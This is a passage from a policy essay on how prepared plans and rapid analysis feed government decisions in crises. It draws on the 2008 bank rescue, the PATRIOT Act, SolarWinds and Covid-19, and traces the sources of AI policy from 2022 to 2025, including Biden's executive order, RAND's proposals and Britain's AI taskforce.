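- whether G20 countries will allow weapons that act without human approval;
- biological threats that language models make easier.

Entrants chose one forecast and wrote advice to a political leader on a standard template. They had to explain the background, set out up to three options with their costs and risks, and recommend one. In its launch post, the Swift Centre promised a three-page template modelled on the papers British ministers receive. The template had grown to four pages by the time of the results. The organiser reasoned that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

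The competition drew 29 entries. The judges had backgrounds in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy in Britain and the United States. The Swift Centre announced no overall winner but picked out four entries, which covered India's exposure to a crash in AI chip stocks, British doctrine on autonomous weapons, preventing deaths from outbreaks linked to language models, and the case for Britain to build its own offensive AI hacking capability. Many people in AI safety would oppose the last of these. A forecast of more AI hacking can support either stronger defences or a new weapon, and knowing how likely the hacking is doesn't determine which response is better.

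Entrants had the forecasts for about five weeks, from the start of March until 6 April, so the competition did not test whether anyone can write such advice in 48 hours. It was closer to preparing advice in advance, starting from a professional forecast. The forecasts looked 18 to 24 months ahead, so the advice can stay useful for a while, though not for long if the technology moves quickly.

The organiser's own theory also favours finished documents. He divides government decision-making into eight stages, ending with officials drafting the law, and says most AI safety work goes into the first two, identifying issues and publicising them. He reports great success from going straight to the later stages with written advice or a complete draft law, but names no case. The Swift Centre said it would help the competition's best entrants reach decision-makers, but the results post reports no decision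 that any entry influenced.

### Two government evaluations

Governments have their own rapid analysts. Unlike Sentinel, they can test a model themselves and already work for the people who need the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025.

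| Model | Announced or released | Evaluation published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |

If windows last ten days on average, as in the cost model, the British findings had a 55 per cent chance of arriving while a window was still open, and the quickest American findings had a 2 per cent chance. R1 had caused the alarm in January, and DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the day before CAISI published.

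CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks to carry out a request in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 for studies of Chinese models. The British institute concentrated on one suddenly urgent question, how well Mythos could hack. It would therefore be unfair to call the American evaluation a failed attempt at speed.

Almost everything that made the British answer possible was in place before those six days. The government had set up the institute in 2023, so the institute already had staff who knew how to test a model for hacking. Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous for public release, so nobody could examine it without the company's permission. The institute also had a simulated corporate network ready, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and had already tested earlier models on it. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding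 in three of ten attempts. A new team would have had no earlier results to compare with this one.

A team that started from nothing on 7 April would still have been recruiting on 13 April. The dates are not enough to calculate exactly how much time an existing team saved, and they exclude any testing before the announcement. But the British case belongs under two of the codes for what a decision rested on, later analysis and a prior institution, because counting it only as a success for quick work would leave out most of what it required.

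The DeepSeek case shows that access alone does not make an evaluation fast. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the developer's permission, but it still took almost seven times as long as the British institute, even for the newest of them. Investigations of incidents can also be slow. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, published its findings on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 about six weeks later.

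Rapid investigation looks less attractive than rapid forecasting for a team of five outside government, because forecasters can work from news and their own judgement, while investigators need access to logs and models that someone else must grant. A small team could still arrange some of that access before a crisis, for instance by signing an agreement with a developer on what the team may see after an incident.

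### How warnings fail

A careful forecaster will raise many alarms about events that never happen. When Sentinel gives a 14 per cent chance of a huge cyberattack, the attack probably won't happen. If a team issued five unrelated warnings at 14 per cent, and every estimate was accurate, there would still be a 47 per cent chance that none of the events occurred. By then, the officials receiving the warnings might have stopped reading them.

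The usual remedy is to agree in advance which actions each level of risk justifies. At a 5 per cent risk, a ministry might check its phone list, and at 30 per cent it might move people onto a night shift. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but adds to the planning that rapid response requires.

Forecasters have the least evidence when speed matters most. For the $15 billion cyberattack, they had three precedents: the computer worms Klez, Sobig and Mydoom. Three in roughly 25 years is about 12 per cent a year, close to their answer, but all three spread in the early 2000s, when email was becoming popular. They are weak evidence of what an AI model can do to a power grid. Citing them was still good practice, because Vivalt and Coville found that people take more notice of a sample size than of an interval.

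Sentinel's ranges are harder to use. One reader asked whether they showed the middle half of the forecasters' answers or the lowest and highest, and guessed the latter. In January 2026 the group put the chance that Iran's regime would fall before March at 8.6 per cent, with a range of 2 to 49 per cent. If those are the extremes, a single outlying forecaster could account for the 49, but an official might reasonably take the range to mean that the team had no idea.

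A sound, clear warning can also fail to reach anyone with the power to act on it. rai and NunoSempere say enough people are already courting officials in Washington, so they would rather publish good work online and let well-connected readers pass it on. They also hope that using forecasters from both left and right will make a warning more credible. By late 2025 the newsletter had 3,936 subscribers, up from 552 a year earlier, and 39 people were paying for it although all of it was free. Its readers included staff of AI companies, diplomats and people in the US government. In July 2026 Sentinel still listed distribution first among its bottlenecks.

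These figures measure output and audience. The founders' review of 2025 lists analyses of Israel's strike on Iran, a possible constitutional crisis in the United States, and bird flu, but no decision that anybody changed because of them. The founders estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce existential risk by 0.035 percentage points, but concede that this may be too optimistic because it comes from their own model. The estimate is weaker evidence of uptake than even an advocate's claim, because it doesn't identify any use of Sentinel's work.

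Sentinel does name one for a different group. It says Epidemic Forecasting, which volunteers set up as Covid-19 was spreading, ended up advising several governments in poorer countries. This is also an advocate's claim, but somebody could check it by asking the governments.

Sentinel's budget of $300,000 a year falls between the cost model's two values for rapid analysis, which are $450,000 if every official who reads the work acts on it and about $68,000 if only 15 per cent do. The comparison is rough, because the model's numbers are assumptions and Sentinel covers wars and pandemics as well as AI. Still, whether such a team is worth its budget may depend more on how many readers act on its forecasts than on a better Brier score. The team could start to measure this by asking its readers.

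## Crises outside AI: prepared plans, quick analysis and what was used

Laws provide better evidence of what was used than briefings do. The US government has published congressional bills in plain text since 1989, so anyone can check whether a clause in a law first appeared in an earlier bill. Political scientists have done this for thousands of bills at once, which gives a rough idea of how often prepared text gets used. For particular crises, officials' memoirs and the dates of documents can provide some of the missing evidence.

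### Text that moves from bill to bill

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, compared sections from all 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills in the 2009–10 Congress. They borrowed their method from genetics, where it finds stretches of DNA that two samples share. The program looks for ten consecutive words that appear in both sections. It then extends the match, adding points for characters that agree and subtracting points for those that don't, and stops when mismatches become too frequent. This means a copied clause can still match after light editing.

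Much of the text that bills share is boilerplate, such as a duty to send Congress a report. The researchers wanted only clauses that gave somebody a substantive new power or duty, so they read 3,400 matches themselves and used their judgements to train the program. In tests it caught 97 per cent of the real matches, but 35 per cent of the matches it flagged were false. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, and the researchers improved the filter before the main count.

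They looked most closely at the 2010 health care law, often called Obamacare. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. Some of these matches are expected, because the 204 bills include the main committee drafts of the reform itself. But 124 sections matched other bills that members of Congress had published before the first of those drafts.

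One such clause gives nursing mothers breaks at work. It closely follows a Senate bill of June 2009 that never left committee, and Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored the same bill in the House, later wrote that the law contained their provision. The matching text and her account together document the link between the bill and the law. The match alone would be weaker evidence, since Wilkerson and colleagues accept that they cannot prove an earlier bill inspired a law. With most laws, the bill may even have copied the law, because a version of the law was public for months before it passed.

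Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, counted "hitchhikers", whole bills that became law inside other bills. Their own summary for LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that about half of all the bills enacted over two decades became law this way. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress and pass about 300. If hitchhikers add roughly the same number again, an introduced bill has about a 6 per cent chance of becoming law. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the count excludes bills that Congress adopted only in part or in a later Congress. The estimate still includes failed proposals, which essays about successful crisis plans leave out.

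Hitchhiking, in which a bill is enacted as part of a larger package, is also becoming more common. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) tracked Senate bills that got beyond committee and found that the number enacted this way rose from 36 in the 2017–18 Congress to 102 in the 2021–22 Congress. This favours short, separable clauses over a complete bill that needs its own vote. Rules on nursing home transparency, for example, had gone through years of committee work before the health law gave their supporters a chance to get them enacted.

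These studies are weaker evidence about crises than they seem. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the crash, had 266 matches with other bills, more than any law except the health care law. But members of Congress had introduced all of those bills in 2009 or 2010, after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The matches show that Congress reused text, but not whether anybody had written it before the crash. To find out, somebody would have to search the bills of earlier Congresses.

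### Whether preparedness scores predicted Covid-19 deaths

Comparisons between countries might show whether preparation helps, even when nobody can trace a particular plan. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. Both had far more Covid-19 deaths per head in 2020 than many countries with much lower scores.

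In a *Lancet* study, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared how 177 countries fared in the pandemic up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

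Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *BMJ Global Health*. Prepared countries are mostly rich, so they have older populations and record more of their deaths, which makes them look worse. The researchers adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that countries failed to record. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Some of the researchers had helped to create the index, which is a reason for others to repeat the analysis, but the problem with unrecorded deaths is real regardless.

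We can't conclude much about advance plans from either result. The index combines laboratories, laws, hospital capacity and written plans, and a country can score well on all of them even if its leaders ignore them. It also scores whole countries, so it doesn't show whether a particular official consulted a plan, which would be more useful to know.

### The 2008 bank rescue

The usual account of the 2008 bank rescue, which gabsherm repeats, mistakenly treats two documents as one. It says that the terms of the $700 billion rescue came largely from a three-page proposal that the US Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

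The older one was a memo. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote down what the government could do if things got worse. They called it "Break the Glass", after the fire alarm. According to Swagel (2009), it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* reports that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson brought both men to discuss it with Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, in April. The memo gave four options:

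1. buy the banks' bad mortgage assets;
2. insure those assets;
3. buy shares in the banks;
4. refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

The memo envisaged a fund of $500 billion, when one estimate put American institutions' mortgage losses at $250 billion. All four options needed approval from Congress, which the writers saw no chance of getting. Three other Treasury officials, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that a refusal might have set off the collapse they were trying to prevent. The Treasury therefore held the memo back.

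Paulson's staff sent the three-page proposal to Congress on 20 September, five days after Lehman Brothers failed. They had spent the night of the 17th on calls with the Federal Reserve, going over options that Swagel describes as familiar from the spring. Paulson chose asset purchases, which had also been his preferred option in the spring. The central idea therefore came from the memo, but the sum was $200 billion larger and the text was new.

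Congress kept the Treasury draft's $700 billion and broad power to buy assets, but added three layers of oversight, limits on executives' pay and a claim on the future profits of any firm that sold assets to the government. The draft would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, and Swagel thinks the oversight was partly a reaction to that. He also calls the draft's brevity a mistake in communication. The short text anchored the negotiation, as gabsherm recommends, but it left members of Congress to imagine the worst about what it omitted.

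Paulson then spent the first money on bank shares instead of mortgage securities. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and the Treasury could not expect to hold even a small test auction before December. After that it might have bought $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Swagel writes that the programme needed at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months. Buying shares was faster, and a dollar of new capital lets a bank lend $8 to $12.

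The memo's third option was to buy shares in banks, but that plan wasn't ready to use either. Staff had been working on a scheme in which the government would match money from private investors, and by October there was hardly any private money to match. Officials, regulators and outside lawyers wrote new terms in four days, and the heads of the nine largest banks accepted them on 13 October.

The Treasury could switch because a clause in the law allowed the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, to buy any financial instrument if market stability required it. Jester and colleagues had doubted the asset plan from the start and had wanted broad authority in case it failed. The clause contributed more to the rescue than any single option in the memo. Swagel believes no House Republican would have voted for what looked like nationalising the banks, so the bill might have failed if the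 Treasury had openly proposed buying shares.

Outside analysts also had some influence. Many academic economists attacked the asset plan and called for the government to buy shares. Swagel found some of them oblivious to politics, but says their calls helped support the eventual switch. Other advice probably came too late to matter. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* advised the Treasury on buying shares and suggested checking with regulators which banks were eligible, but it appeared on 9 October, the day the Treasury's own sprint began. Any similarities to the Treasury's plan therefore don't show influence.

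| Decision in 2008 | What it rested on | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September: take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Prior institution (a legal power granted on 30 July) and later analysis (an August review of their books) | Documented trace |
| 19 September: guarantee money market funds | Prior institution (an existing emergency fund) and rapid consultation with the industry | Documented trace |
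| 20 September: ask for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets | Earlier text (the memo's first option) | Documented trace |
| 3 October: oversight and limits on pay | Negotiation in Congress, where the wording came from is unclear | Unknown |
| 13 October: buy bank shares | Earlier text for the idea, later analysis for the terms | Documented trace |
| 12 November: abandon asset purchases | Later analysis | Documented trace |

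The traces in the table are officials' own accounts, mostly from Swagel, who wrote half the memo. Jester and colleagues, who disliked the memo's leading option, give much the same account of the memo, which supports his.

The immediate result was good. The premium banks charged one another on one-month loans fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to about one after the government bought shares in banks and guaranteed their debt. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, because they came together. Jester and colleagues report an overall profit for taxpayers, though they are judging their own programme. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

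Waiting for a crisis had a hidden drawback. To get the money, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell Congress that the financial system was close to collapse. Swagel thinks this contributed to the sudden stop in spending that autumn, although he can't say by how much. Any plan that a legislature will pass only in a catastrophe has the same drawback, because someone has to warn of the catastrophe publicly to get it passed.

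In October 2007, the Treasury asked for public comments on a blueprint for reforming financial regulation, which it published on 31 March 2008. Because the blueprint came out two weeks after Bear Stearns fell, some newspapers mistook it for the Treasury's response to the crisis.

### The PATRIOT Act

George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Justice Department had sent Congress a draft on 19 September. Nobody designs a long surveillance law from nothing in eight days, and several of its main parts were indeed older:

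- *Wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone.* Criminal investigators had been able to get these since 1986. The Clinton administration asked for wider wiretap powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and Congress left most of them out of the antiterrorism law it passed the following year. The PATRIOT Act extended these wiretaps to intelligence cases.
- *Records of whom people contact online.* In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed updating the rules for logging telephone numbers so that they covered the internet. The Act did this.
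- *Money laundering.* A House committee had approved a bill against foreign money laundering in 2000, but it stalled.
- *Business records.* A 1998 law let the FBI get records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms, in intelligence cases. Section 215 of the Act widened this to "any tangible things" from anyone.

So gabsherm is right that proposals had been waiting, but a list of similar ideas doesn't show how much of their wording survived. The same department asked for similar powers under two presidents, which makes a direct path likely. Wilkerson and colleagues' method could settle much of this, because the bills of the 1990s exist in plain text and the computing for one Congress took a couple of hours.

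Some of the Act was new, including a provision that many of the surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2005. Members of Congress added it because they worried about what they were passing.

The expiry dates did less than their supporters hoped. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent and renewed the other two, including section 215, only temporarily. That year a secret court began to accept section 215 as a basis for collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. The public learned about the programme in 2013. A federal privacy board then reported that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised it. Congress ended bulk collection that year, nearly 14 years after adopting section 215. Of the four cases,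 this is the clearest example of speed locking in a bad policy. The expiry dates gave Congress several chances to review the policy, but legislators who did not know how officials were using the power had little information on which to judge it.

### The Solarium Commission and SolarWinds

On 13 December 2020 Americans learned that hackers had broken into several federal agencies through an update to software from the company SolarWinds. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in 2018, had published its report nine months earlier. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. gabsherm presents the commission's report as a plan that was ready when the crisis came.

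The dates don't fit that story well. The biggest batch of the commission's recommendations, about two dozen, became law in the annual defence bill. The House passed the final text on 8 December and the Senate on 11 December, two days before the breach became public. The president vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode him on 1 January. The breach may have made legislators slightly more willing to override the veto, but they had agreed on the bill's contents before it became public.

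The commission's membership probably helped. Four of its 14 commissioners were sitting members of Congress, who could put the recommendations into a bill that Congress passes every year. There is good evidence here that an existing institution advanced text written earlier. The case is also a strong example of advance work, though it did not need a crisis.

It is harder to say who deserves credit for the reporting law. The commission had recommended one, but senators had been arguing over similar cyber legislation since at least 2012. SolarWinds was followed by the ransomware attack that shut the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. An attempt to add a reporting requirement to the next defence bill failed that December. Congress then included it in a large spending act in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Any of these three crises or the many earlier proposals could have shaped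 the law, so until somebody compares the drafts, we can say at most that its text resembles the commission's proposal. The law left the details to the federal cybersecurity agency, which did not propose rules until 2024. It is still unclear whether the law has made anyone safer.

The claim that about 80 per cent of the recommendations were carried out is also generous, even as a measure of what the commission achieved with or without a crisis. The 2024 figure comes from the commission's own successor body, CSC 2.0, and includes recommendations that were only nearing implementation. A year later, CSC 2.0 reported that nearly a quarter of the recommendations it had counted as fully implemented had lost that status.

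### Covid-19

In 2016, National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page pandemic playbook that listed questions for officials to ask and decisions to make at each stage of an outbreak. In March 2020, Politico reported that the Trump administration had not followed it. Officials replied that the playbook was out of date and that other plans had replaced it.

They had a point about the other plans. On 13 March the US government adopted a Covid-19 response plan that, according to its title, officials had adapted from an existing pandemic crisis plan. Officials therefore used one existing plan but not the playbook, and the American response was still poor. This makes the playbook weak evidence that plans go unread, and even weaker evidence that reading it would have saved many lives.

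When Covid-19 arrived, Britain's pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and criticised the strategy as outdated and hard to adapt. Officials lost time because they started with assumptions about influenza, which they expected to spread whatever they did.

The best-known success of rapid analysis came in the same weeks. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. That day the prime minister asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and Britain locked down a week later. The White House also issued guidelines to slow the spread on 16 March. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, told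 reporters that new information from a British model had influenced the guidelines.

An official's account on the day links Report 9 to the American guidelines. The link was even more direct in Britain, because Ferguson sat on the committee that advised the government, and its members had discussed his team's results before the report came out. He had written much of the model's code more than a decade earlier to study influenza. Report 9 counts as later analysis, but it relied on old code and Ferguson's existing place on the committee, much as the British evaluation of Mythos relied on an institute that already existed.

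The analysis's effect on the outcome is disputed. The worst case assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, so it could never be tested against events. The inquiry judged in 2025 that the government had acted too late, and cited an estimate, also from a model, that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. If that estimate is roughly right, the analysis was useful and would have been much more useful on 9 March.

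Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, a major success of the pandemic response, built on earlier laboratory work. In 2017 researchers, including a team at the US National Institutes of Health, published a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. The method, developed for a different coronavirus, MERS, changes two of the protein's building blocks. Chinese scientists released the genome of the new virus in January 2020. Moderna and the institutes settled on a vaccine design on 13 January, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 63 days later.

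The Moderna, Pfizer and several other vaccines contain those two changes. Like the odd threshold copied from a blueprint, the changes are too specific to be a coincidence, so this case gets the highest grade of proof. Watson and colleagues, another Imperial team, estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. Besides the laboratory work, this required governments to pay for trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

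### How far these cases carry over to AI

Nearly all the people whose work was used were already in government or advising it, so an outside team's documents will probably take longer to reach policymakers. The text-reuse studies suggest a more hopeful route, which is to get a clause into someone else's bill. The defence bill comes up every year, so an AI clause that fits in it doesn't have to wait for a crisis.

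Officials in 2008 also had better access to the facts than officials are likely to have in an AI emergency. When Paulson wanted to know whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were solvent, a Morgan Stanley team went through their books and answered within weeks. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A government would benefit from having a legal right to see that data before a crisis, whichever plan it ends up using.

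Preparation was more useful when it covered a whole class of events. The spike protein work applied to a virus nobody had seen, and the Treasury's memo held four options, so the others were still useful when the first failed. Britain's influenza strategy covered only one disease and did badly. For AI, this favours tools that work on many models and a short list of legal options over a detailed plan for one disaster. But the Treasury also needed a broad legal power to change course, and officials can stretch such a power in secret, as they did with section 215. An AI law would therefore need regular public reports on how officials use it, as well as an expiry date.

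New institutions may not last until the next emergency. After SolarWinds, the Biden administration set up a board to review major cyber incidents. According to gabsherm, it is one of several bodies that have since gone dormant or been dissolved, some in the middle of an investigation. A plan that relies on such a body needs a backup.

Lessons about timing are the hardest to transfer to AI. At the cost model's assumed rate of ageing, the bank memo would have kept about 80 per cent of its value by September 2008 and the spike protein work about 30 per cent by January 2020. The protein work had in fact lost almost none of its value, because coronaviruses had not changed in the way that mattered. Proposals for cyber reporting were still usable after ten years of argument. gabsherm argues that AI advocates will not have as long to try again, because the risk changes while they regroup. A rule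 about who must report an incident may age as slowly as the cyber proposals did, but a rule tied to a particular capability or size of training run could be obsolete before its first hearing.

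## AI policy windows from 2022 to 2025

The first big AI policy window opened gradually and stayed open for more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. President Joe Biden signed his main response, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, 230 days after GPT-4's release. With the average window of ten days used in the cost model, practically no window would last 230 days. Someone who started work the day GPT-4 came out had time to write a plan, get criticism and revise it.

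The period is therefore a poor test of speed, but it is more useful for studying where decisions come from because governments published so many drafts.

### Seven companies and an executive order

In July 2023 the White House got seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to make eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft and label AI-generated images and sound. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies the commitments only to models more powerful than any then on the market. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

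The commitments give the AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as an example of a standard that companies could share. NIST had released the framework six months earlier, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The release came after ChatGPT, but Congress had required the framework in the January 2021 defence bill that carried the Solarium Commission's recommendations. The October 2023 executive order also takes its legal definition of AI from that bill.

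The executive order built on the commitments, according to Fortune (2023) on the day Biden signed it and Ben Buchanan, then the White House's special adviser on AI, in a podcast on Audioboom. The texts support this. AGORA's archived copy, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), lists the tests whose results companies had to report until NIST wrote guidance. These tests cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect the world, and self-replication. The commitments list the same four subjects in the same sequence, followed by bias, which the executive order omits from this list. Four items can be arranged in 24 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance, although two drafters might independently put weapons first.

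The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report on their most powerful models. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, objected that the Act exists to get physical goods made and stockpiled, and that Biden had stretched it to collect information. Using a broad old power can save months in a crisis, but opponents may then argue that its use is unlawful.

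For cloud computing, the White House could build on a half-finished rule on customer checks, begun before ChatGPT existed and for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) asked for comments that September. Biden's order added a duty to report foreigners who train large AI models on American computers. When Commerce proposed the combined rule in January 2024, it drew on the 2021 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

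Biden's own interest seems to have affected the priorities. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that in April 2023 staff showed Biden ChatGPT, deepfake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog. Fortune links his push for labels and watermarks to the prospect of such fakes. A think-tank president had already recommended watermarking to the Senate in March, but the demonstration probably made it a higher priority.

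Much of the order was a list of tasks with deadlines from 90 days to a year. NIST, for example, had 270 days to write guidelines on testing. This resembles the two-stage version of Kingdon's theory, in which officials commit to act first and work out the details later. Outside specialists who missed the drafting of the order could still influence the guidelines.

### RAND's six proposals

The think-tank president was Jason Matheny of RAND. He had worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and had brought Buchanan in from Georgetown University, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The article criticizes both men's links to a major AI donor. Buchanan replied that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and his senior staff.

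Matheny's public proposals became more specific as the window opened. On 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4's release, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) suggested that officials consider tracking powerful computing hardware and its uses. On 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told another Senate committee to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Six months later, the order required companies to report all three under that Act.

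This is a closer match than a shared wish for safety tests, because few people would have thought of that law. The cluster sizes are less similar. Matheny's example of a cluster worth reporting had more than 1,000 AI chips. The order's reporting threshold was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best widely sold at the time.

The order's training limit of 10²⁶ operations matches a different RAND proposal. On 19 September, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested security rules for models trained with more than that number of operations, which was several times more than any developer had used. But Jeff Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the White House had been working on it for months. The match may show contact between RAND and the drafters, but it doesn't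 show who influenced whom. If RAND was already advising the drafters, Alstott may have taken the number from them, or they may have settled on it together.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed in a September 2024 letter that the order includes all six of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A comparison of the recommendations with Section 4 of the order, which covers safety and security, doesn't support his claim.

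| Alstott's recommendation | Closest part of Section 4 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Report large clusters, secure them and check who uses them | Owners report clusters; identity checks cover foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| Make developers protect powerful models from theft | Developers report what protection they have | Partial |
| Assess models independently and hold back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results | Weak |
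| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | An advisory board, with no safe harbour | Weak |
| Make gene synthesis firms check their customers | Voluntary standards, with pressure through federal research grants | Partial |
| Screen synthesised genetic material for pathogens | The same standards | Partial |

The order mostly turned the duties to act that RAND had proposed into duties to report. Relying on existing powers let the president act quickly, but he could require less under them than Congress could have through new legislation.

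Cruz's letter also cites a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order, especially for Section 4. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, but a spokesperson later mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true if Matheny's staff did the work.

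Matheny and the spokesperson both confirmed that RAND gave some help, but the drafts are not public. If they were released, someone could compare them with the final text in an afternoon and see which sentences survived. Until then, the evidence is graded as an advocate's claim supported by a strong resemblance.

Other people also helped draft the policy. NIST's *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024) names Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as one of the lead drafters, and an official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning. Landers and Barr's sources say Barack Obama helped draft the policy, but they describe only meetings with company heads and members of Congress. An outside team without former colleagues in the White House is unlikely to be received as RAND was.

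### Britain: a plan that changed its purpose

On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out, the British government announced a taskforce on *foundation models*, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. The announcement was part of an update to the country's foreign and security policy, and the taskforce was meant to give Britain "sovereign capability" in the technology. In April ministers gave it £100 million, and by then safety had become a larger part of its purpose.

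In June Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, appointed Ian Hogarth to run it. Hogarth was a technology investor whose widely read essay in April had warned of a race towards "God-like AI". In his first progress report, in September, he wrote that the department had just one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited academics, signed agreements with outside testing groups and put the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on an advisory board. By September the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the summit in November Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute evaluated Mythos in 2026 under a newer name.

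The plan from before GPT-4 supplied a budget and a place in government, and people who arrived later decided how to use them. The plan was wrong but still useful, because money meant for building British models could pay for testing other people's. The government could not have repurposed a finished specification for a British chatbot in this way.

Several earlier proposals resemble what Britain did. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should measure and monitor AI capabilities themselves. In February 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called for British general-purpose AI systems, and in June it proposed a national laboratory for researching and testing safe AI. The February proposal is close to the taskforce's first purpose, and the other two to its second. Each could have influenced ministers, but an official who had tried ChatGPT might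 have reached the same conclusion alone. Without an official's account of which papers the government considered, the grade is resemblance only.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. That left less than five months to arrange it. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Leading developers also agreed that governments could help to test their models before release. The declaration set no binding rules, which partly explains why governments agreed to it so quickly. A prepared treaty might have helped if governments had wanted obligations, but the organisers chose a text that all the governments could accept by the autumn.

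### The European law that had to change

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A program that screens job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach was hard to apply to a model that can screen applicants, filter spam and write a poem, because its developer may not have specifically intended any of these uses.

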